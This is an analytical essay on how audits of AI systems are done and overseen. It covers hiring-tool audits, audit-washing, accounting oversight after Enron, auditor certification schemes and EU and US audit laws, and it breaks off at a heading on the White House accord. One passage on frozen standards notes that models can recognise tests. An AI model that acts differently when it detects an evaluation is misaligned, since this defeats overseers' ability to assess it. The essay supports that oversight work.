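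Young and colleagues add that pymetrics used the paper's acceptance in its marketing and described its product as "independently audited". The company web page they cite for this phrase is dated May 2020, before the audit took place, so it is poor evidence that the conference paper led to the claim. The phrase is a problem regardless of when the company used it, because buyers cannot tell from it what the audit left out.

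Wilson and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about money. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. They also stated that the company's employees did not write or alter the audit's methods or results. The separate final report supports this, because the auditors wrote it alone and anyone can compare it with the paper. Their defence is convincing on payment and authorship but less so on scope, because safeguards on how the audit answered its five questions could not make up for the questions it left out.

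Engler considers the pymetrics audit much more thorough than HireVue's, and notes that its auditors, Wilson and colleagues, had other sources of income. But he recommends that auditors generally not assume good faith, and Wilson and colleagues assumed that the code and data they received were the ones in use. They did watch an employee build and release a model, which makes deception less likely.

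### Why sound audits often change nothing

Even an audit that finds real faults may leave the system unchanged. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, reviewed 341 academic studies from 2018 to 2022 and examples of work by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms and consultants. They found that only some audits led to the kind of accountability the auditors wanted, such as a redesigned product, a fine or a ban.

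The results seemed to depend heavily on who did the work:

| Who examined the system | What tended to follow |
|---|---|
| Academics | Often unclear; press coverage and occasionally changes to the system |
| Journalists | Action by regulators, lawsuits, changes to the system |
| Campaign groups | Successful lawsuits, temporary or permanent bans |
| Governments | Fines and new standards |
| Consultants | Mostly unclear or unstated |

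The non-profit law firm Foxglove took up cases that led the British government to stop using an algorithm for sorting visa applications and to reverse the grades that another algorithm had given to school-leavers. A consultant who finds the same faults can normally only report them to the client.

The comparison is only suggestive, because Birhane and colleagues chose their non-academic examples rather than sampling them at random, and counted even press coverage as an effect. Campaigners also publicise their victories, while consultants often can't discuss their work, so some consultants may have persuaded clients to drop harmful systems without anyone else hearing about it.

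Facebook's civil rights audit was scathing, but nobody could compel the company to adopt its proposals. Facebook commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and chose Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, to lead it. Her final report, in July 2020, described some of Facebook's decisions about posts by President Trump as "significant setbacks for civil rights". Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the proposals but not "every change they call for".

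In 2021, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen revived many of the same criticisms. Murphy maintained that the audit had achieved important results, and it may have. But Goodman and Trehu see a risk of audit-washing in such cases, because a company can get credit for inviting criticism without acting on it. The Facebook report was so harsh that it can hardly have made the company look safe. The more serious failure was that the findings carried no consequences.

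Public anger can sometimes supply the consequences. Deborah Raji, who worked on the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, told The Markup that people could easily understand bias in face analysis because they could see the photographs and the error rates. She thought it would be harder to get them to care about a biased algorithm that sets interest rates. Publicity therefore works best against faults that are easy to picture, which may not be the most harmful ones.

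### Whether a weak audit is better than none

Some people accept these criticisms but still want companies to start with whatever audits are available. MacCarthy, a policy expert, told HR Brew that a good standard might take "a decade or two", and that it would be a mistake to wait when companies could apply the four-fifths rule now. Engler also thinks HireVue's audit was slightly better than a purely private review. He points to Amazon, which discovered that its software for analysing CVs was biased against women and eventually shut it down. The public found out only years later, from a reporter.

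A weak audit usually contains some information, and a buyer who understands its limits can't be worse off for reading it. But many buyers will treat it as a substitute for their own checks. Suppose 50 of 100 hiring tools are harmful. Without audits, buyers test the tools themselves and catch 30 of the harmful ones, so 20 remain in use. Now suppose a weak audit catches 5. If buyers skip their own tests for every tool that passed, 45 harmful tools remain in use. If they keep testing and catch three-fifths of those 45, only 18 remain.

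The numbers are invented, but they show why neither side can be right in every case. A weak audit helps if people add it to their other checks and does harm if it replaces better ones. It can also do harm if legislators drop a stricter rule because companies are already paying for audits. Liz O'Sullivan, whose company monitors AI systems for bias, saw another harm in the HireVue case. She told The Markup that turning a careful analysis into marketing undermined the whole field's legitimacy, which makes it harder for people to trust good auditors.

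MacCarthy's proposal therefore works best if companies describe the result modestly. Readers told that "in 2025 the software selected women at 83% of the rate for men" learn something useful and have reason to ask more, but they tend to stop asking when told that it was "independently audited for fairness". Ryan Carrier of ForHumanity, applying his strict definition of an audit, told HR Brew that the HireVue and pymetrics reports were "a consulting gig". That seems harsh on the pymetrics team, whose safeguards were probably better than those of many certified professionals will be, but an employer reading only the word "audited" could not have told the two reports apart.

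### What a reader can check

A reader with the full report can often tell a serious audit from a reassuring one without technical training. Some auditors now make this easier. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a tool for testing job applicants' soft skills, has separate headings for the auditor's independence, the opinion and the matters out of scope. The headings do not guarantee good answers, but they show a reader where to look. The most useful questions are probably these:

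- **Is this the system in question?** The report should name the product, the version and the dates. The pymetrics audit, for example, did not cover models that the company had customised for particular clients.
- **What did the examiner leave out?** If the list of exclusions contains the harm that worries the reader, a good result is irrelevant.
- **Could the system have failed?** Someone should have fixed the criteria before the tests, and a reader should be able to imagine a result that would have counted as failure.
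- **What did the examiner see directly?** Running tests on the original data is much stronger evidence than reading the company's account of its own tests.
- **Who paid, and who could change the text?** Payment before the findings and a contractual right to publish bad news are both good signs. Silence on either point is a bad one.
- **Where are the numbers?** The report should give results for each group, including combinations such as Black women, and state how many people had missing data.
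- **Did anyone check the repairs?** A list of remedies marked "done" means little if the examiner took the company's word for it.
- **Does the announcement match the report?** In HireVue's case, a reader could have found the difference over the word "representative" in a few minutes.

If a company announces that it has passed an audit but won't release the report, readers cannot answer most of these questions, so they have about as much reason to trust the announcement as any other advertisement.

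## What would hold auditors to account

A careful reader of a published audit can find out what the auditor left out, but usually not whether the auditor did the rest of the work properly. Suppose the auditor of the warehouse screen never compared the employer's list of applicants with the software's records, and so missed a month in which the screen selected hardly any women. The report would still look complete. Five things could protect its readers:

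- Entry requirements: before the auditor takes on clients, somebody checks that they are competent and have no disqualifying ties.
- Binding standards of work: a written rule requires auditors to compare the two sets of records.
- Inspection of completed audits: an outsider opens the auditor's files and notices that the comparison is missing.
- Discipline: somebody has the power to fine the auditor or stop them from auditing.
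- Liability: people who relied on the report and lost money can sue the auditor.

These parts work poorly on their own. Without standards, inspectors can only object that they would have done the audit differently. Without inspection, a disciplinary body hears only about failures that become public by accident. Liability can deter careless auditors without the other four, but it mainly helps people who relied on the report, such as an employer that bought the screen because of it. A rejected applicant never read the report and might struggle to convince a court that the auditor owes them anything.

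### Enron and the oversight board

American financial auditors had some version of all five parts before 2002, but their own profession ran much of the system. The energy company Enron overstated its profits by $1.5 billion while Arthur Andersen was its auditor. Andersen also earned consulting fees from Enron, and according to *Outsider Oversight*, its fear of losing such a lucrative client is widely thought to have contributed. Under peer review, accounting firms were supposed to catch failings in each other's work, but Deloitte's review of Andersen, which came out a few weeks after Enron went bankrupt, was favourable.

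Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises.

| Part | Before 2002 | After 2002, for audits of listed companies |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | A state licence | A state licence, and the firm must register with the PCAOB |
| Standards | The profession wrote them | The PCAOB writes them and the SEC approves them |
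| Inspection | Other accounting firms | PCAOB staff, every year for the largest firms and at least every three years for the rest |
| Discipline | State boards, the SEC and professional bodies | The PCAOB can also fine firms and individuals or bar them |
| Liability | Investors could sue | Largely unchanged |

The Act's main change was therefore to move standards, inspection and much of the discipline outside the profession. It also stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner who leads an audit to rotate. The evidence for rotation is mixed. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which companies corrected their past accounts more often in the first two years after a new partner took over. This suggests that new partners find errors their predecessors missed, although they also know less about the client.

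Andersen's collapse shows why small penalties are useful. A jury convicted the firm in 2002 of obstructing justice after its staff shredded Enron documents, and its clients left. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had almost ceased to exist, and thousands of employees who had never seen Enron's accounts had lost their jobs. A regulator will hesitate to impose a penalty that destroys a firm, but it can fine a careless partner without much risk to anyone else.

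### Whether inspection improved audits

*Outsider Oversight* cites two studies that suggest PCAOB inspections work. One found that auditors the board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, which mostly audited foreign companies listed in the United States. However, the countries that barred inspections may differ in other ways that affect audits. The other study found that inspections raised quality by prompting weaker firms to leave the market. That is good for investors but would be less welcome in a field that already has too few auditors.

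Journal of Accountancy reports that the board's own inspections for 2025 found significantly fewer cases than in 2024 where a firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Auditors may have improved, but inspectors could also have become more lenient or chosen easier audits to inspect. Journal of Accountancy's *Agentic accounting has arrived* reports that in late 2026 the board was restructuring its enforcement and proposing to end inspections of some audits of stockbrokers. These steps show that oversight can shrink, though they do not prove that the board has become lenient.

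All of this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat experiment's, because nobody can remeasure a company's true profit the way engineers can remeasure smoke. Inspection probably improves audits, but it is hard to say by how much. Inspectors also need training. In a study of food safety that *Outsider Oversight* cites, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent.

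### What auditors said in 2022

In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and colleagues (2022) give the fullest early picture of the people who audit algorithms. They identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in the work, received 152 survey responses and held ten interviews with leading practitioners. Only 56 of the survey respondents had taken part in an audit themselves.

Auditors had hardly any common standards. Of the auditors, 7% used a standardised framework and set of tools, and an internal audit lead at a social media company said there were "literally no standards". Of everyone surveyed, 75% described regulation of AI audits as absent or barely present, and 1% thought it sufficient.

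Outsiders could not have inspected much of the work either. The researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven linked to some documentation and four to results, although 82% of respondents wanted the law to require some disclosure. Several auditors blamed confidentiality agreements with clients. The auditors respondents most often named as the best had all published at least one audit, so publishing does not seem to have hurt their reputations. But respondents may also have named them because their work was available to read.

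Auditors had little power over their clients. Of the 43 who answered, 65% had no commitment from the client to fix problems within a set time, and 80% of auditors had recommended changes that the client never made. An auditor should not have to answer for harm that follows when a client ignores good advice, so an inspector would need to see both what the auditor recommended and what the client did.

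Respondents to a survey by Costanza-Chock and colleagues strongly favoured compulsory audits (95%), but accreditation of auditors was among the least popular of 13 regulatory options, and 75 people ranked it last. Most respondents were not auditors, so the low ranking can't be dismissed as auditors protecting themselves. Respondents may have wanted other rules first without opposing accreditation. Costanza-Chock and colleagues still recommend formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation, partly because many auditors worried that their peers were not rigorous. The sample was small and mostly American, and the survey is now four years old.

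### The schemes on offer in late 2026

Several organisations have since tried to supply what was missing. The international standards body ISO has the most developed scheme for firms. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 sets out how an organisation should manage AI, for example through policies, assigned responsibilities and regular reviews. A company that wants a certificate of compliance hires a certification body. In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025), which sets rules for these certification bodies on top of the general standard for certifying management systems. Accreditation bodies can use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess them.

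ISO lists clauses in ISO/IEC 42006 on conflicts of interest, liability, competence, complaints, appeals, the withdrawal of certificates and how long an audit should take. The rules on audit length are useful because a certifier that competes on price has a reason to send too few people for too short a time. BSI, the British standards body, says in *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) that the standard has extra rules on staff competence because the market is new. Some certifiers started before these rules existed. According to the audit firm Sensiba, the American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO 42001 in September 2024, ten months before ISO/IEC 42006 came out.

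A certifier that does poor work can lose its accreditation. But companies can hire an unaccredited certifier, and the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI rather than how a particular system behaves. The employer with the warehouse screen could earn a certificate while the screen kept rejecting Black women at a much higher rate than men.

Other schemes certify individuals. In 2025 ISACA, an association of information technology auditors, introduced a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit for people who already hold a recognised auditing or accounting qualification. Holders pass an exam, keep up their training and follow a code of ethics, and ISACA can discipline those who break it. The certificate is a sensible entry requirement, but an exam cannot show whether someone later skipped the comparison of records. ForHumanity certifies practitioners too, and its licences for auditors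 restrict conflicts of interest. If it takes away a licence, the former holder can still work for clients who don't require one.

The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, which Bak-Coleman criticised for its gaps, relies mainly on disclosure. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should state who they are, what they examined, what access they lacked and what limits the company put on publication. These disclosures help readers judge a report. The forum also recommends baseline terms for contracts between evaluators and developers. But it is a voluntary association, so an evaluator who disclosed everything but did careless work would face little penalty from it beyond embarrassment.

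The British government has moved more slowly. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, does not bind auditors. It proposed a consortium to draft a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, as steps towards certifying or registering professionals. This order seems reasonable, because there is little point in registering people before anyone has agreed what they should know. The roadmap also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

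The newest scheme comes from the AICPA, the professional body of American accountants, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It is in a pilot phase, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the *Journal of Accountancy*.

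The scheme pairs two existing examinations, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. In a SOC 2 examination, licensed independent accountants assess an organisation's controls over its information systems (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*). AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents. The software company Fieldguide (2026), which holds an AIUC-1 certificate, says that certification involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, with tests at least every quarter.

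The accountants' half has nearly all five parts. Accountants follow professional standards and need a licence, which they can lose for misconduct. They also undergo peer review, and the Journal of Accountancy reports that the AICPA has issued guidance to help reviewers spot weak SOC 2 work. But peer review did not expose Andersen, and these safeguards do not make an accountant good at testing AI agents.

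AIUC's role raises questions about independence. The audit firm Schellman describes AIUC as offering certification, auditing and insurance for AI agents. As an insurer, AIUC would lose money if it certified dangerous systems that it also covered, which gives it a reason to be careful. But it also gains customers when more companies seek and get certificates. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, has had one of its own AI systems certified and is joining the consortium that helps shape the standard. AIUC's co-founder hopes this will lead to a broader relationship in assurance. If it does, KPMG could help write the rules under which it both holds a certificate and works for other companies.

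| Scheme | Who is bound | What someone checks | What can follow a bad audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Certifiers that want accreditation | Staff competence, impartiality, procedures | Loss of accreditation |
| ISACA's certificate | People who hold it | Knowledge and continued training | Loss of the certificate |
| ForHumanity | Its licence holders and certified practitioners | Training and conflicts of interest | Loss of the licence or certificate |
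| AEF-1 | Evaluators who adopt it | Disclosures, mostly by readers themselves | Public criticism |
| British roadmap | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| AICPA and AIUC | Accountants and accredited firms that take part | The accountants' half, through peer review | Loss of an accountant's licence; consequences on the AIUC side are less clear |

By late 2026, entry requirements and standards exist, but an auditor can usually ignore them. Inspection covers only a small part of the work, and the usual penalty is losing a credential that the law did not require. Courts could still hold an auditor liable under the general law of contract, negligence or fraud, but they have hardly tested this for audits of machine learning. *Outsider Oversight* surveyed American audit schemes, and in every one where the auditee chooses and pays an outside auditor, the auditor must be accredited. New York's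 audits of hiring software are unusual because the auditee chooses and pays the auditor, but the auditor needs no accreditation. When Illinois ordered audits of the largest AI developers in 2026, the Chicago Tribune's *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026) remarked that the law described a profession that does not exist.

### Three proposals for an overseer

Deborah Raji, the lead author of *Outsider Oversight*, presented a plan for an oversight board at a conference in 2021. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021) describes the plan's three parts. A national incident reporting system would show which systems to audit first. A board would certify auditors, set standards and oversee audits. A regulator, perhaps the Federal Trade Commission, would then require companies to give certified auditors access to data.

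In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji and her co-authors add that the board could require auditor rotation, forbid auditors to sell other services to auditees, and discipline those who break the rules. They also want a register of all audit reports, or at least summaries of them. The New York employers that paid for an audit and then kept it private could not have done so under such a register.

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" to oversee audits of the companies that build the most capable models, based closely on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It would be a non-profit so that it could compete for experts by paying more than a government does. It would write standards subject to government approval, accredit auditors, revoke credentials, and impose fines or refer serious cases to the authorities. To inspect an audit, it might have a second auditor repeat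 the work with the same access. Until a law creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reports on how good the audits are.

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for an American-led standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. By September, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

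A body that tests models would itself need oversight. If companies set it up, they would probably give it good access and could start quickly, but they would also have a say in the rules for their own products. FINRA has power over brokers largely because the law requires most of them to join. If a developer can leave after a bad result, the testing body will find it hard to insist on that result. Miranda Bogen, who wrote *Assessing AI*, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change how companies behave without other tools, such as measurement standards, compulsory repairs and a clear division of responsibilities.

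Raji's board looks best suited to systems like the hiring screen, because it would both police auditors and help them get evidence. For frontier models, the proposal from Brundage and colleagues has more detail on disciplining auditors. The two could coexist. An inspector who understands impact ratios may know nothing about biological weapons, and in the 2022 survey, 73% of respondents preferred several agencies that each know one industry.

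The details of any such scheme matter a lot. Farley and Lansang (2025), in *AI Auditing*, argue for compulsory audits by professionals under government oversight. They imagine an auditor who finds that an insurer is overcharging some neighbourhoods because its data is out of date. The auditor draws up a plan to fix the problem and adds controls to the company's systems, and later audits check compliance. If the same auditor did those later audits, they would be in the same position as the consultant who certifies a system built on their own advice. American financial auditors are not allowed to design the accounting systems they audit.

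### Standards that freeze poor methods

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that official standards often take years to change, while AI systems can change within months. A standard written in 2024 might have required only black-box tests, and auditors might still be following it now that models can recognise tests. Cathy O'Neil of ORCAA told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared the law would define an audit too narrowly. Among their respondents, 47% wanted regulation to define audits explicitly and 53% preferred it to provide only standards and guidelines.

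Evidence from accounting supports arguments both for and against detailed rules for auditors. *Outsider Oversight* cites a study in which Belgian auditors made fewer errors and became more independent after their standards moved towards fixed rules. It also cites research suggesting that very detailed rules encourage auditors to tick boxes and neglect their own judgement in unusual cases.

Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit and let the methods change. One could also fix some rules of conduct now. Auditors should keep their files, disclose their ties, state their scope and check that the records are complete. Progress in AI is unlikely to make any of these rules obsolete. The choice of tests needs to stay flexible, but very frequent revision has a drawback. Sensiba says that AIUC-1 changes every quarter, which keeps it current but makes it harder to compare a certificate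 from March with one from December.

### Critics and small firms

A licence could also exclude the people who have found some of the worst problems. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) argues that audits by researchers and civil society are vital to the oversight of AI. Many of these auditors could not afford an expensive qualification, and a board with close ties to industry might refuse them one. The risk is serious because the field is already commercial. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) describes traditional audit firms, standards bodies, share prices and venture capital as its main drivers.

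Licensing auditors may not improve their work. *Outsider Oversight* cites several studies in which stricter or looser licensing rules for accountants made no meaningful difference to quality, and another in which stricter rules for dentists did not improve patients' outcomes. Licensing also tends to reduce the number of people who offer a service. The paper therefore proposes that a professional organisation accredit auditors instead, with some regulatory oversight, and that accreditation be open to journalists, law firms and public interest groups. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation take limited roles in audits.

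Much of the problem disappears if a credential is needed only to sign a legally required audit or to see confidential records. Nobody should need permission to repeat *Gender Shades*, which used public services and public photographs. But critics would still depend on the board for access to confidential records, so its membership would matter. A board made up of accountants and AI companies might accredit a large consulting firm easily and find reasons to reject a campaign group.

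Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that smaller developers will go without assurance if it costs too much, and she would match the requirements to the risk. Her warning is reasonable, although Schellman sells accredited assurance and would gain from almost any rule that required it. A study cited in *Outsider Oversight* found that listed companies spent an average of $2.2 million complying with the financial reporting requirements of Sarbanes–Oxley. That is far more than a start-up that makes one hiring tool could pay.

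### Liability and legal protection

Heavy liability might drive auditors away from the systems that most need examining. Suppose an auditor charges $500,000 to audit an AI developer, and there is a 1% chance that a court will make the auditor pay for a $100 million loss. The expected cost is $1 million, twice the fee, so a sensible auditor would decline the job. If the court makes the auditor pay only for its share of the fault, say 5%, the expected cost falls to $50,000. The auditor could then take the job and would still have a reason to be careful.

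Brundage and colleagues see a case for giving auditors some legal protection, often called a safe harbour. They use the term both for protecting people from punishment when they test a system and publish what they find, and for limiting what a hired auditor has to pay if a conclusion is wrong.

The need for the first kind is well documented. *Outsider Oversight* reports that researchers at New York University who studied Facebook's advertising received a cease-and-desist order, that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and that the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. A journalist told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the biggest barrier was probably an American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Automated data collection often breaks a website's terms of service, and the journalist feared this could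 count as a crime. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into discrimination by algorithms did not violate the Act, but the journalist still felt at risk.

Brundage and colleagues propose protecting testers who act in good faith, report problems responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. The protection should cover cancelled accounts as well as lawsuits, since a company can stop a tester by cutting off access. Developers can offer it without a new law by publishing rules that permit testing and promising not to retaliate, as many already do for people who report security flaws.

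Limiting the damages a hired auditor pays is riskier, because it may leave nobody to compensate the victims. Suppose a law gives the auditor full immunity and shields the developer for passing an audit. If the system then causes a $100 million loss within the audit's scope, the victims would bear all of it. Brundage and colleagues call this a liability gap. They warn that a broad shield in exchange for a shallow audit by unqualified people would leave almost everyone worse off.

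A better rule would make the auditor pay for its own negligence and the developer pay the rest. In the example, the auditor would owe $5 million and the developer $95 million. Protection should also depend on whether the auditor followed accepted practice. A court can decide this only if written professional standards already define accepted practice, so liability rules depend on those standards almost as much as inspectors do.

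### Who oversees the overseer

An oversight body can fail in the same ways as an auditor. Audit firms may persuade it to protect them from competition, AI companies may hire its staff, and a government may use it to reward its friends. Brundage and colleagues recommend varied sources of funding, strict rules on conflicts of interest, and a board with many members from outside both industries. They would also let several governments appoint and remove board members, so no single government could control the body. This could work, but governments that disagree about AI may also disagree about who should sit on the board, which could leave the body unable to punish anyone.

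Each level of oversight can be easier to check than the one below it, so the chain of overseers need not be endless. Few people can judge whether an auditor tested a language model properly, but a legislator or a journalist can much more easily find out how many audits the auditor's overseer inspected last year, how many it found inadequate, and whether any auditors lost their accreditation.

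## What laws and public pledges ask of auditors

Several governments now require or encourage outside examinations of AI systems, and in September 2026 six large AI companies promised to arrange their own. Nearly all of these rules bind the company being examined. They require much less of the auditor, and most set no penalty for poor auditing.

The table compares six arrangements. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are European Union laws, and the EU's code of practice is a set of voluntary commitments for developers of general-purpose models. SB 315 is an Illinois law on the largest AI developers. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 regulate AI auditors, including a new kind of body called an independent verification organisation, or IVO. The White House accord is a promise made by the six companies.

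| Arrangement | Who may examine | Against what criteria | With what access | What becomes public | What can happen to a poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Independent organisations with relevant expertise | The Act's duties for very large platforms | Data, premises, answers to questions | A redacted report and the platform's response | A fine for misleading the regulator, but not for careless work |
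| AI Act, high-risk systems | Often the provider itself, sometimes a "notified body" | The Act's requirements, usually through technical standards | For notified bodies: documents, data and, as a last resort, the model | For many systems, an entry in an EU database | A notified body can lose its status |
| EU code of practice | Qualified outside evaluators, with exceptions | Mostly the developer's own risk framework | Enough access to test the model | Summaries, where necessary | Nothing specified |
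| Illinois SB 315 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The Act and the developer's own safety framework | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing specified |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Registered auditors, some of them designated as IVOs | State law, and standards the state has yet to identify | Nothing guaranteed | No duty to publish audit reports | Loss of IVO designation |
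| White House accord | An "independent external auditor or evaluator" | The company's own controls | Nothing specified | Nothing specified | Nothing specified |

### Very large platforms in the European Union

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for a yearly audit. The audit checks whether they have met their duties under the Act, such as handling reports of illegal content and assessing the risks their services create. The platform chooses the auditor, as the factories in Gujarat once did, but within tighter limits. The auditor must not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before the audit or the 12 months after it. The fee cannot depend on the result, and the same firm can audit a platform for at most ten years in a row.

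The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer questions. Within three months of receiving the report, it must publish it, whatever the findings, and explain how it will respond to the recommendations. It may remove confidential material. The publication requirement is a clear improvement on New York City's bias audits, which an employer can pay for and then keep private.

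The first reports came out in late 2024, many of them from large accounting firms. Auditors reached a separate conclusion on each duty, and typically found that a platform complied with most duties but not all. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with a small gap in its procedures can get the same overall opinion as one that ignores a serious risk. Some auditors reached no conclusion on duties that the European Commission, which enforces the Act against the largest platforms, was already investigating. This was cautious, but readers probably wanted to know about those duties most.

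In *Taming the Few*, published in 2021 while the Act was still a proposal, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt warned that a handful of very large clients could capture the firms that audit them. The legal scholar Daphne Keller argued in a 2024 essay, *The Rise of the Compliant Speech Platform*, that audits push platforms towards the measurable parts of content moderation. An auditor can easily measure how quickly a platform answers complaints, for example, but not how often it answers them correctly. Even for speed, the Act requires only that platforms handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" manner, without specifying a number of hours. If a platform decides that three days is timely and its auditor accepts this, the platform has set the standard for its own audit.

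The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover without waiting for an auditor to find a fault. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million after an investigation that began before the first audit reports came out. It can also fine an audit firm up to 1% of turnover for giving it misleading information. But under the Act, nobody licenses these auditors, inspects their files or bars a careless one from auditing again.

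### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The AI Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on the market. Hiring software counts as high-risk, so the warehouse screen would need one if its maker sold it in Europe. The maker could carry out the assessment itself. It would check its own quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, then sign a declaration that the screen complies. Makers can also assess their own systems for most other high-risk uses the Act lists, such as credit scoring and marking exams. New York City's rules on hiring software would bar the maker from auditing the screen because it built the tool.

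Outside examiners called notified bodies handle the rest. Biometric systems, such as face recognition, need one if the provider has not fully applied the recognised technical standards. Products that already need outside approval under other EU laws, including many medical devices, keep their usual examiner, who must now also consider the AI. A notified body can see training data, and can demand the model's parameters if other checks have proved insufficient.

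Notified bodies are more accountable than any other examiners in the table. A national authority checks their competence and independence before designating them, monitors them, and can suspend or withdraw the designation. They must also carry liability insurance. But the EU has reserved this treatment for a minority of high-risk systems, and most AI has not needed any of it yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives standards bodies time to write the technical standards, without which assessors have little to assess against, but it leaves applicants without the Act's protection for longer.

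The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them for large-scale risks, and can use the code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. Signatories agree to bring in independent outside evaluators as well as running their own tests. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The second exception is understandable because so few people do this work, but a developer may also fail to find an evaluator because it offers little time and a restrictive contract. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined when the code came out.

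### Illinois, New York and California

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) is the first American law to require independent audits of large AI developers. It became law in July 2026, and the audits start on 1 January 2028. It covers companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must hire a third party every year to check whether the company has complied with the Act's section on safety frameworks.

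That section is about catastrophic risk, which means a model's contribution to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The audit therefore wouldn't cover a discriminatory hiring system. The developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, so the auditor applies two sets of criteria, one from the legislature and one from the developer. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards only once a model can design a new biological weapon without human help. An auditor can confirm that no model has reached this threshold, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold is sensible.

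The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The Act does not define a financial interest, require a cooling-off period or explicitly ban auditors from auditing their own advice. A firm that helped write a developer's framework in 2027 might therefore be able to audit compliance with it in 2028. The pool of candidates will be small. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects that traditional auditors may lack the technical knowledge, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

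The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These are reasonable precautions against theft, but they make it harder for the auditor to keep a file that an inspector could check later. Illinois has not appointed anyone to inspect such files.

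The report must list the people who did the audit, their conflicts of interest, their method and the information they reviewed, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing what was redacted. Even the Illinois attorney general is entitled only to a redacted report, on request. Illinois has also exempted auditors' working papers from its freedom of information law, so a journalist could not get them from the state.

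Under the Illinois Act, a developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The maximum penalty under the Digital Services Act for a company of that size would be $30 million. The Illinois Act sets no penalty for auditors, even for careless work.

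A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This provision could do more against audit-washing than the audit itself, because the attorney general could take to court a developer that presented a narrow audit as a broad endorsement, as HireVue did.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, require much less of outsiders. According to Latham & Watkins, both laws require a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but not to commission an audit. A developer could meet the requirement with a paragraph about one short round of tests. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully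 for more in both states.

### The White House accord

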